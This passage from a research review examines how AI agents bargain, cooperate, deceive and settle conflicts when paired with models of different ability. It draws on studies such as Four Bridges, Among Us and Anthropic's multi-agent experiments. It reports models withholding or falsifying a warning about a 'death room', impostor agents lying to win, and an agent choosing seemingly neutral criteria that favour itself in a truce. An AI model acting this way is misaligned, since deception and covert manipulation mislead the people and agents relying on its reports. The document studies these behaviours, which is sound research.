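| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
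| Qwen3-Max buys | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Averaged over both roles, Gemini-3-Pro takes 55.7% from GPT-5.2 and 58.9% from Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5.2 takes 53.7% from Qwen3-Max. Liang and Xu conclude that a provider's bargaining profile can override capability, because Qwen3-Max is highly capable yet the weakest seller.

Qwen3-Max does better as a buyer than Gemini-3-Pro against every seller in the table. Gemini-3-Pro still has the highest average against other companies' models, with 66.7% of the surplus compared with about 60% for Qwen3-Max. This is only because Gemini-3-Pro's average includes buying from Qwen3-Max, the seller that concedes the most, while Qwen3-Max's average excludes its games against itself.

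Whether provider outweighs capability here depends on how capable Qwen3-Max is. Liang and Xu call a model a flagship because it is at the top of its company's range, but the three companies' top models need not be equally strong. If a general rating put Gemini-3-Pro first, GPT-5.2 second and Qwen3-Max third, it would exactly match the order of the results averaged over roles. That would be weak evidence for capability, because a random ordering of three models has a one in six chance of matching. A stronger objection to explaining the results by capability alone is that a model that is simply weak should do badly in both roles, yet Qwen3-Max is the strongest buyer of the three.

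### Reasoning effort and patience

Zhang and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets did not reliably improve bargaining. Liang and Xu set GPT-5.2 to low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more effort shortened the negotiations but did not change the buyer's share by a statistically significant amount. Reasoning budget and LMArena rating are therefore poor substitutes for each other as measures of a capability gap, even though Zhang and colleagues count both as capability.

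Patience had a much larger effect on the split than either model tier or provider. In the flagship pairings, buyers got 80.6% of the surplus when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but 46.1% when these were reversed. In Anthropic's book-swapping experiment, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because telling an agent to haggle hard changes its manner, whereas a discount factor that both sides know changes what each deal is worth to them.

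When players differ in patience, an exploitation index also depends on which division of the surplus is used as the baseline. In Liang and Xu's game, fully rational players would give the buyer only about 13% of the surplus when the seller is the patient one, but language models in self-play gave the buyer 40.2%. The seller therefore took nearly 10 points more than an even split would give it and 27 points less than rational play would, so it counts as exploitative by the first standard and as a pushover by the second. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* uses the second standard, comparing models' results in auctions, markets and public goods games with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A Nash equilibrium predicts what selfish players will do, whereas the Nash bargaining solution, despite the shared name, is a standard of fair division.

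### The claim that better models do not bargain better

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reach the most sceptical conclusion, that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. They used a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

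This is weak evidence about capability gaps. All four models are small OpenAI models, and each played 100 games only against itself, so any improvement shared by buyer and seller would cancel out. A price of $225,000 gives the buyer the whole surplus, which again shows an imbalance between the roles but is little evidence of skill. The human comparison has a similar limit, because two equally poor negotiators can also agree on a middle price.

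Shah and colleagues' tests of bargaining power are more informative. They changed the prompts so that one side had either a good alternative to the deal and plenty of time, or a poor alternative and little time. A competent negotiator should get a better price from a stronger position. But when the prompt included details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano's typical price was $235,000 whether the seller was strong, the seller was weak, or the buyer was strong. The model was evidently not using its position. A capability ranking would be little help in predicting how agents like this split a deal, since fixed habits determine the price. Liang and Xu's results suggest that newer and larger models have this problem to a lesser degree, because all nine of their models' splits shifted towards the more patient side, though less than theory predicts.

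### Bargaining skill

The largest tournament among these studies supports the view that some models are consistently better negotiators, and it describes what those models do. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations at Yale among five frontier models, each of which both bought from and sold to every other. Neither side knew the other's reservation price. Agents made binding offers separately from their messages, so no one had to guess whether a price mentioned in a message was an offer.

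In this tournament, the best model opened far above its cost and then conceded in measured steps. It got the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of completed deals. A seller who starts high and comes down slowly can get a high price from a buyer who values the item highly and still sell to one who values it less. As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share and completed the fewest deals. That model would get a high safety score if quick concessions counted as cooperation, even though its behaviour missed more of the possible gains.

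The gap between strong and weak models also depended on the price of the goods. Strong models took a steady share at every price level, while weaker ones did well only on valuable items, where the range of acceptable prices was wide enough that they could make mistakes and still do well. Testing the same models only on expensive items would therefore show a smaller capability gap than testing them on cheap ones.

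*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise reports that some frontier models systematically earn higher payoffs than their counterparts, which it calls strategic dominance. Any of the explanations so far could account for one model dominating another. The winner may reason better, know more about haggling, or be less inclined to give way.

Bergemann and colleagues' training experiments show that a large bargaining gap can exist between two versions of one model with the same size and pretraining. The researchers first trained two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate example negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them complete fewer deals. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results, then restored the deal rate, but the models lost part of the surplus. The reward was the same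 for accepting a bad offer as for walking away, so the models learned to close deals.

The reinforcement stage used a single frontier opponent, so the trained model's score against that opponent may not reflect general skill. However, the models learned in the imitation stage to bargain in proportion to an item's value, and this habit did carry over to opponents they had not faced in training.

### What "capability" has to mean

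These studies measure at least three different things: general ratings such as LMArena's, which record how much people like a model's answers; bargaining skill; and a provider's training style, which shapes how readily its models concede and which side they favour. The three are related, but *SidConArena* (2026), a trading game with auctions and negotiated exchanges, found that a recent and generally capable model can still bargain poorly.

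A simple formula shows how studies that use different measures can disagree without contradicting each other. Let agent i's share of the surplus against agent j, averaged over both roles, be

share = 50 + b × (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) + (sᵢ − sⱼ)

where R is a general rating, b is the effect of one rating point, and s is everything else that makes a model a tougher or softer bargainer. Suppose b is 0.05 and s ranges from −5 to +5. Two models 300 rating points apart differ by 15 percentage points because of their ratings and by at most 10 because of s. Two flagships 40 points apart differ by only 2 because of ratings, and by up to 10 because of s. A researcher with 30 models spread over a wide range will report that capability governs the split, and a researcher with three flagships will report that the provider does. Both will be right about the same world. The formula still assumes that b is constant, which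 the GPT-5.2 pairings already make doubtful, and estimating b from real pairings is harder than it looks.

One remedy is to measure bargaining skill directly. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses cases from a business school's negotiation course and finds that GPT-5 matches or beats students who had taken it. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives 39 models separate Elo ratings for each game, including bargaining. Such ratings should be better than LMArena's at predicting who gains. But if a rating comes from negotiation payoffs, higher-rated agents take more from lower-rated ones almost by definition, so that result wouldn't show whether general progress in AI will widen the gap.

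A general rating is the right measure for that question, and Zhang and colleagues' upward trend is the best evidence available. To tell whether the trend comes from capability or from the companies that build the most capable models, testers would need models from several providers at each rating level, with each pair tested in both roles. Comparing a single provider's small and large models, such as the two from OpenAI, holds more of the training style fixed but cannot show how another provider's models will behave.

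## Cooperation in repeated games when partners differ

Most language models react to the other player's earlier moves, so an agent's overall cooperation rate in a repeated game depends on both how it reacts and which moves it faced. Two probabilities help separate these effects.

### Reciprocation and forgiveness

An agent's reciprocation is the probability that it cooperates after the other player cooperated in the previous round. Its forgiveness is the probability that it cooperates after the other player defected. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocation of 100% and a forgiveness of 0%. If a counterpart cooperates in a share x of rounds no matter what the agent does, then

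cooperation rate = x × reciprocation + (1 − x) × forgiveness

Affonso measured both probabilities for 25 models. The last two columns below apply the formula to three of them:

| Model | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Rate if the partner cooperates 90% of the time | Rate if the partner cooperates 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 75% | 9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 62% | 23% |
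| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 15% | 21% |

Gemini 3 Flash looks more cooperative than GPT-4o Mini when the partner cooperates in more than about 52% of rounds, and less cooperative when the partner cooperates less often than that. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more with partners that defect than with partners that cooperate, so a tester who paired both models only with defectors would rank it above Gemini 3 Flash.

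Most counterparts also react, so the formula applies to both players round by round. Suppose two copies of Gemini 3 Flash both cooperate in round 1 and then follow the probabilities in the table. An occasional defection almost always provokes another, so they cooperate in 51% of the first 10 rounds but only 14% of the first 50. If GPT-4o Mini, a more forgiving partner, replaces one copy, the remaining Gemini 3 Flash cooperates about as often in the first 10 rounds (48%) but more than twice as often in the first 50 (31%).

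These calculations simplify by assuming that only the other player's last move matters. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found that a model's own previous move generally influenced its next one more than its partner's did. The two probabilities, reciprocation and forgiveness, also leave out earlier moves. A grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. Its forgiveness is zero, like tit-for-tat's, but its reciprocation depends on whether the partner has ever defected. Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders close to grim trigger because they forgive so rarely, but rare forgiveness is equally consistent with tit-for-tat.

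The amount of history a model sees can also change how often it cooperates. In a public goods game, where players choose whether to pay into a shared pot, *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama-4-Scout cooperated 100% of the time when it saw no earlier rounds and about 70% of the time when it saw 80. Llama-3.3-70B stayed at or just under 100% at every history length. Both models answered without reasoning first.

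### Three cooperators and a defector

The sharpest contrast between self-play and cross-play comes from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They tested four open models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each pair played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the direct condition, the models answered with a single word, Cooperate or Defect.

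Their main measure is the Nash distance, which is how far the players' overall shares of cooperation and defection lie from a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. If the players cooperate in shares a and b of the rounds, the distance is

d = √(2a² + 2b²)

Two constant defectors have a distance of 0, and two constant cooperators have the maximum distance of 2. Two players who each cooperate once in 50 rounds have a distance of 0.04.

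In self-play, each of the three larger models had a distance of exactly 2.00 in all ten repetitions, while Llama-3-8B had an average distance of 0.04. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then ran all 12 ordered pairings of different models. The larger models cooperated fully with one another, again with no variation. Every pairing that included Llama-3-8B had an average distance between 0.07 and 0.09, so neither player can have cooperated in more than about three of the 50 rounds on average. The larger partner therefore switched to defecting almost at once, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call contagion.

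Llama-3-70B would thus score 100% on a cooperation test with one partner and at most about 6% with another. The lower score mostly reflects the pairing, but it also shows that Llama-3-70B stops cooperating when its partner defects, which self-play could not show.

The Nash distance is a poor substitute for a cooperation rate when it is not close to 0 or 2. The distance is 1.41 if one player always cooperates while the other always defects and exploits them, but also if both cooperate in 71% of rounds. Exploitation can also occur when the distance is low. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also used matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. When Llama-3-70B played itself with randomness in its answers switched off, both copies alternated between heads and tails in step. The distance was 0 because each side chose heads half the time, yet the same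 player won all 50 rounds.

### Was it the weak partner?

Cooperation collapsed only in pairings that included Llama-3-8B, the only model under 32 billion parameters. It was also the only model that defected in self-play, so the collapses may reflect its tendency to defect rather than its low capability. A large model or a one-line program that always defected might have had the same effect.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos provide evidence against the size explanation by changing the presentation of the game in steps. They removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" and described a neutral task, then rescaled the payoffs without changing the incentives, and finally replaced the words Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. These are the cooperation rates in self-play:

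| Presentation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| As above, with Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models' full cooperation depended on how the two actions were labelled. With neutral labels, they mixed cooperation with defection, and Llama-3-8B became the most cooperative of the four, though its cooperation rate varied a lot between runs. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one of these games, 31% in another and at most 2% in the other four.

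The named version also stated that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium, and every model received a general instruction to maximise its own payoff. Removing the statement about the equilibrium hardly changed the results. The instruction stayed in place, so in that version Llama-3-8B may simply have been following it.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured which action Llama-3-8B's internal state favoured after each layer. On the named game, the early and middle layers favoured Defect. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95% in the late layers, before the last layer lowered it to 39%. This rise disappeared when the labels were Circle and Square. By fixing the value of a single internal quantity, the researchers could move the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0% to 93%. The model's size and knowledge stayed the same, so this is good evidence that its defection came from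 its disposition.

One of their claims about larger models does not hold up. They argue that the size of the last layer's correction matches how three of the models play when reasoning step by step. But this argument relies on counting Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when by their own definition it means that both sides always defected.

The relabelling tests all used self-play, so nobody yet knows whether the mixed pairings would still collapse under other presentations. Rerunning the 12 pairings with the neutral description and rescaled payoffs would test this directly, because all four models cooperate at high rates in self-play under those conditions. If pairs with Llama-3-8B also cooperated, the model's size could not have caused the original collapse.

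Other results also suggest that a cooperation rate may be specific to the test that produced it. Han and colleagues had five commercial models each play a copy of itself in 10,000 ten-round games, in five languages and with the payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Changing the multiplier changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, although in theory it should have no effect because it leaves the incentives unchanged. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. A ranking of these models at one payoff scale may therefore not hold at another.

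### Sixteen models in cross-play

Affonso avoids loaded words by labelling the actions with arbitrary letters such as J and F. He paired sixteen models with one another, and most cooperated with copies of themselves about as often as they did with other models on average, or more often.

Reciprocity probably explains much of this. The pool includes GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cooperate at most 13% of the time even after the other player has cooperated. A reciprocating model meets these defectors in cross-play but not in self-play, so its cross-play average falls. The defectors hardly respond to cooperative partners, so their averages do not rise to match.

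Similarity between partners may add to the effect. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, in four games, one of which was a public goods game. Models with more similar internal representations achieved better results together. Self-play is the extreme case of similarity, so it may inflate the scores of models of any ability.

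Affonso treats the self-play rate as an upper bound on cross-play for most models, which fits his pool in short games but is not a general rule. In the calculation with Gemini 3 Flash, self-play gave slightly more cooperation than cross-play over 10 rounds but less than half as much over 50, because another copy of an unforgiving model is a bad partner in a long game. Adding a few defectors to the pool, or removing a few, would also change every reciprocating model's cross-play average.

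Size does not consistently predict cooperation in this pool either. Ministral 14B had a cooperation rate of 37.5%, while the much larger LLaMA 3.3 70B had a rate of 19.9%. Cooperation fell across successive versions of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) to 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash). Newer models are usually more capable, so these opposite trends suggest that capability does not determine cooperation.

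### What the headline rates compare

The nine frontier models in Affonso's data played only against fixed strategies, so his headline rates compare models that faced different opponents. The other sixteen may not have faced the same mix of opponents either. A complete design would give each of them the same number of cooperation games, but the published counts range from 262 for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 616 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

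The reciprocity data show roughly how much this matters. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 50%. The two models' headline rates, 71.5% and 39.8%, differ by 32 percentage points. If both had faced opponents that cooperated half the time, the formula gives 49% for Opus and 37% for Haiku, a gap of 12 points. Even with opponents that always cooperated, the gap would be 24 points, the difference between the two models' reciprocation. The rest of the 32-point gap must come from the opponents or from the way play developed with them.

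This correction probably goes too far, because a model's own play partly determines how its opponents behave. GPT-5.3 also played only fixed strategies, but they had cooperated in just 53% of its preceding rounds. Strategies such as tit-for-tat reciprocate, and GPT-5.3 cooperates much less than Opus, so some of the cooperation that Opus met resulted from its own play. The comparison between Opus and GPT-5 Nano is safer, since at the same opponent cooperation rate of 50%, Opus would still score 49% and GPT-5 Nano less than 2%.

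The same problem affects Affonso's conclusion that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability does. Developer accounts for about 40% of the variation among the 25 published rates, but sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. The four most cooperative models are all from Anthropic and played only against fixed strategies. Developer may be the best of the predictors he considered, but it is a weak guide to how any one model will behave.

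### Whether reasoning models cooperate less

A reasoning model produces a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which usually makes it better at mathematics and planning. If reasoning also made models more selfish, cooperation would fall as capability rose. The claim became well known through Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, who used a public goods game. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so an agent's payoff from this stage was

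(20 − own contribution) + 1.6 × total contributions / number of agents in the pool

With all seven agents in one pool, a contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so each agent earns the most by keeping everything, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes. Each round, agents can also choose to join a pool whose members can pay to reward or punish one another.

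The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama-3.3-70B) on average, and they never free-rode (gave 5 tokens or fewer). OpenAI's early reasoning models gave much less. o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and free-rode in 69% of cases, while o1-preview averaged 9.2 and free-rode in 51%. But every reasoning model in the comparison came from OpenAI, while the others came from three developers, so the difference may partly reflect how OpenAI trained its models.

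The results for o3-mini, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran at three levels of reasoning effort, do not fit the main finding. As effort increased, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, but its average payoff fell from 43.7 tokens per round to 41.5 and then 37.0. Agents get 40 tokens if nobody contributes, so at high effort o3-mini did worse than that. Punishment is probably the reason, because each token spent on it takes three from the target, and o3-mini at high effort punished more relative to its rewarding than any other model. More reasoning would therefore appear to help o3-mini cooperate if a tester scored contributions, but to hurt cooperation if the tester scored group payoffs.

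Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, made a closer comparison by testing reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same four developers. Their public goods game had four players and a single round, and each model decided 100 times whether to contribute. Affonso's data include three similar pairs, all tested within his sixteen-model pool on a mix of cooperation games:

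| Test | Models | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado, one round | GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |
| Affonso, mostly ten rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without and with thinking | 28.5% | 26.5% |
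| | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5, without and with thinking | 39.8% | 39.3% |

In the single-round game, reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family, though only slightly for Claude. In the other experiment, where most games were repeated, reasoning made little difference, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated somewhat more than its non-reasoning counterpart. The number of rounds is a plausible explanation. Careful reasoning about a single round leads a model to conclude, correctly, that keeping the money pays more, but in a repeated game the model can also conclude that cooperating now will make others cooperate later. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments also differ in other ways, including model versions and wording.

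Reasoning can reduce cooperation even in repeated games. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked their models to think step by step, Llama-3-70B went from full cooperation with itself to almost none over 50 rounds, and both Qwen models' cooperation also fell sharply on average. The models had been told to maximise their own payoff, and reasoning may have led them to give that instruction more weight. The content of the reasoning steps may matter too. GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when Li and Shirado had it work through 15 steps that it wrote itself, and in a shorter example they describe, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

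More recent models seem to use reasoning to tell situations apart. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 against counterparts with different strategies. The counterpart's strategy accounted for 84% of the variation in cooperation that other factors left unexplained, and reasoning models tended to give it more weight than non-reasoning models. In a harmony game, where cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does, only the reasoning models cooperated every time. If this holds more widely, a reasoning model's cooperation score will depend even more on its partner.

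Cooperation already depended heavily on partners in the older models. Li and Shirado placed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in every possible mix, for ten rounds. Groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time throughout, while groups of only GPT-4o stayed near full cooperation and earned more than five times as much. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began at 95% and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 cooperated more, until their rates were nearly equal and the group's overall rate was below 50%. A tester who scored only the first round would rank GPT-4o far above o1 on cooperation, while one who scored only the last would find little difference. Within the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it received a share of what GPT-4o had contributed to the pot.

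## Trust, deception and group decisions when members differ in ability

A deception succeeds only if someone believes it. A group can miss a decisive fact because the member who knew it kept quiet or because the others ignored it. Scores for honesty, gullibility and conflict therefore depend on every agent involved, just as cooperation rates do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) deals with this differently in two experiments. One uses scripts to play the other agents, while the second runs all members of a group on the same model.

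### Catching a scripted liar

In the first experiment, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts send it partly overlapping reports, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter. Nobody warns the listener that a source may be unreliable, but it can work this out because false reports eventually contradict honest ones.

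Anthropic compares each listener with a naive policy that accepts every report and an ideal one that discounts the liar's reports correctly. If the naive policy gets 60% of decisions right, the ideal one 90% and the listener 75%, the listener has closed half the gap between the two policies. Newer Claude models closed more of the gap. In the routing task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

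Every listener faced the same scripts, so these differences come from the listeners. However, the scores measure resistance to only one kind of liar, which works alone and doesn't try to avoid being contradicted. A more capable liar could lie only about facts that no other scout reports, and Mythos 5 might do much worse against it.

### Groups that have to pool what they know

The second experiment uses hidden-profile tasks, which *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces to the psychologists Stasser and Titus. Each group member gets a different set of facts, and the facts they all share favor the wrong choice. For example, four people choosing between two job candidates might all know three strengths of candidate A and one of candidate B. Each also knows a strength of B that the others don't. Each person therefore prefers A, by three strengths to two, even though the group as a whole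 knows five strengths of B.

Anthropic had groups of four discuss a choice between two options and then vote, in 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 reached a majority for the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Voting by coin toss would give the right option a majority 31% of the time. Some models did worse than that, which can happen because the shared facts are misleading.

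A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the groups failed at exchanging information rather than at reasoning about it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) relies on the same comparison. But neither design can tell a failure to speak up from a failure to listen. As a simplification,

group success = chance that members voice the decisive facts × chance that the others accept them

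A 30% success rate could come from a model that always speaks up but rarely listens, or the reverse. Because the success rate is the product of the two probabilities, it cannot exceed either one. Mythos 5's 85% therefore means that it must have done each 85% of the time or more, at least among copies of itself.

Mixed groups could help show whether a weaker model fails to share facts or fails to use the facts that others share. A tester could give all the decisive facts to one Mythos 5 agent and group it with three copies of the weaker model. If the group still failed, the weaker model would probably be failing to use what it was told. If the group succeeded, the weaker model's usual problem might be failing to share facts, although Mythos 5 might also be more persuasive than another copy of the weaker model. Anthropic reports results only for groups in which every agent runs the same model.

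As Anthropic points out, the lie-detection task punishes too much trust and the hidden-profile task too little, so making a model more sceptical would improve one score and hurt the other. The next table shows how two invented listeners would change places when the honesty of their sources changes:

| Listener | Accepts true reports | Accepts false reports | Correct when 90% of reports are true | Correct when 30% are true |
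|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 80% | 83% | 41% |
| Wary | 60% | 20% | 62% | 74% |

A single gullibility score would depend on how often the tester's sources lied. Reporting the acceptance rates for true and false claims separately avoids this, though both may still change with the liar's skill.

### Honest warnings that others ignored

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) score the speaker and the listeners separately. In their game, four agents running on different models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, worth 2 points to an agent that has a room to itself and less to agents that share. An agent that chooses the fourth, a "death room", loses 1 point. One agent knows which room this is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. Each of eight frontier models played the informed agent 49 times, alongside the same mix of other models.

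The informed agent counted as deceptive if it misled the others or withheld what it knew. By this broad definition, deception rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. A developer's more capable models did not deceive less often. Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest of the three Claude tiers, deceived in 59% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one tier above Terra, in 90%. Every agent was instructed to maximise its score, and the informed one was told that its knowledge was secret, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

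These large differences in behavior hardly affected outcomes. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 81% of the runs where the informed agent named it openly, compared with 95% of the other runs. The layout probably explains part of this, because four agents that spread out to avoid sharing will put someone in every room. Disbelief also seems to have contributed. Among agents that played with an honest informed agent, 44% of those that questioned the warning entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that did not.

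Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without identifying that agent. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 100% to 18% for Opus 5 and from 90% to 0% for Sol. Honest warnings also began to work. When the informed agent was honest, someone entered the death room in 0.4% of runs, down from 88%.

The models were the same in both versions, so a single sentence of information changed how honest they were and how much their honesty helped. Casey and colleagues suspect that the others pressed the informed agent to identify itself, which forced it to either do so or lie outright. Grok 4.6 made false statements in 28 of its 49 runs in this version. If questioning does have this effect, a model's honesty could look quite different when its counterparts are too weak to ask good questions than when they are stronger.

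An honest agent's results also depend on how it phrases its warnings. In another test, Casey and colleagues made Qwen3.6-27B more honest, either by adjusting its internal activations or by training it further, with three copies of Gemma 4 31B as listeners. The model was honest in 92% of runs with the strongest adjustment and 94% with the training. Nobody entered the death room in runs with the adjusted model, but someone did in 22% of runs with the trained one. The trained model's warnings were shorter, and 37% of listeners questioned them, compared with 4% for the adjusted model.

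### Deception ratings

Games with hidden roles offer another way to score deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had 18 models play a game in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without the crew identifying them and voting them out. Over 2,054 games, each model earned a deception Elo from its results as an impostor and a detection Elo from its results as a crewmate. Both start at 1500. The expected chance that an impostor with rating Rᵢ beats a crew with average rating R꜀ is

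E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R꜀ − Rᵢ) / 400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is its predicted chance of winning. An impostor rated 1600 has a 64% chance of beating a crew that averages 1500. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't.

The Elo formula gives less credit for beating crewmates with low ratings, but it cannot correct for a pool in which every detector is weak. An impostor that wins half its games will settle at about the same rating as the crewmates it faces. If weaker detectors replace all the crewmates and the impostor wins 76% of its games, the two sides will settle about 200 points apart. Because everyone started at 1500, part of that gap will normally appear as a higher deception Elo for the impostor, even though it lies no better than before.

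Impostors also win if the game reaches 50 time steps, so a crew that is slow at its tasks can raise an impostor's rating even if it believes none of the impostor's lies. Like a werewolf's win rate, the rating measures skill at deception rather than a tendency to deceive.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier reasoning models are much better than other models at deceiving but about the same at detecting deception. Team size may exaggerate this contrast, because an impostor makes up half of its team and a crewmate only a fifth. If a team's strength is the average of its members', a model 200 points better than the rest in both roles would raise its team's average by 100 points as an impostor but only 40 as a crewmate. It would win 64% of games as an impostor and 56% as a crewmate, so it would look better at deceiving despite being equally good at both. In a separate test of two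 models, Llama 3.3 70B did better as an impostor and the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. This fits the conclusion, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Ratings from later versions of the game are not on the same scale. *Lies We Can See* (2026) gives agents a first-person view of a three-dimensional world and uses six crewmates instead of five. The extra crewmate alone could change how often an impostor wins. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a text version to study what agents say to one another, which comes closer to measuring conduct than a win rate does.

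### Three copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible goals. Three copies of a model each had instructions to convert the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Each episode could end with a truce that all three accepted, with one agent prevailing by force, with all but one giving up, or without a settlement. Over 120 episodes per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

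The 98% truce rate among three copies of Mythos 5 does not predict how Mythos 5 would behave with a weaker model. A truce requires every agent to agree. If the three copies decided independently, each must have agreed about 99.3% of the time. Replacing one of them with a model that agrees 30% of the time would lower the truce rate to about 30%, even if the other two behaved as before.

Mythos 5 might also behave differently against a weaker model, because it might win. Continuing to fight equally capable copies causes losses and may achieve nothing. In some episodes, one Mythos 5 agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Tests among copies cannot show whether it would give up a victory as readily against an agent that posed no threat.

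Copies of a model may also agree unusually easily because they arrive at the same solutions. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model independently chose the same name for their branch of a project. A different model might not recognise or accept a settlement that seems obvious to Mythos 5.

The truce rate also doesn't reflect the terms of the truce. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to keep. One agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language, and the losers conceded. A weaker agent might accept worse terms than another copy of Mythos 5 would, and the episode would still count as a truce.

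### Which member predicts a mixed group's result

Experiments on groups that mix models of different ability mostly measure accuracy rather than safety, but they show how much one member can affect a shared score. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks. The strongest member should matter most when one correct answer is enough and the group can recognise it, and the weakest when every step has to succeed. When a group averages its members' estimates, individual errors can cancel out.

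When five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters voted without discussion on questions with one right answer, their vote was 7.8 percentage points more accurate than the average member but 2.5 points less accurate than the strongest. A group chosen from stronger models scored 83.2%, which was closer to its best member's 86.8% than to its average member's 61.0%. When asked for rough numerical estimates, the group of 7-to-8-billion-parameter models beat even its best member, with an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude compared with 1.80. Groups made up of copies of one model gained little from averaging because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

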